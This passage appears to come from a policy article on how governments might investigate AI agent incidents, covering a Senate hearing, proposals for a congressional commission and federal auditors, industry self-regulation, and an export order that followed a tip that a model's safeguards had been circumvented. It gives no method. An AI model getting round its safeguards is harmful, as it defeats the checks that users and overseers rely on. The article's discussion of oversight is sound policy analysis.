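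Congressional committees can investigate without a new law, because they can already subpoena documents and witnesses. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the Hugging Face incident on 30 September, where METR's president testified (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But a hearing lasts a few hours, and a committee would need technical staff to do what METR did over six days. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of public and private members. One of Baird's two precedents, the commission on the attacks of 11 September, led to a major law within months. The other, the Aspin–Brown commission on intelligence, reported in 1996, and by Zegart's count agencies fully carried out one recommendation in ten that decade.

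Others want a permanent body of auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food, and that outsiders cannot reliably judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would give the job to federally funded research centres. It criticizes an executive order that has the government both set the standards for testing models and verify the results, because nobody outside would catch the government's errors. Such centres would avoid the dependence on AI companies that Gyges complains about, but they would depend on the government instead.

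For now the White House prefers the industry to regulate itself. An official told Curi that the companies' leaders "are not 12-year-olds" and could slow their models down if they thought the situation was dire. OpenAI has published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for complicated ones. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety group SaferAI, called such efforts good but insufficient because they depend only on the companies' goodwill.

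On 12 June the US government issued an export-control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* reports that the order followed a tip from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, rather than a systematic evaluation. The government could stop a model within days of hearing that its safeguards had failed, but it had no established body to investigate why anyone had thought they would work.
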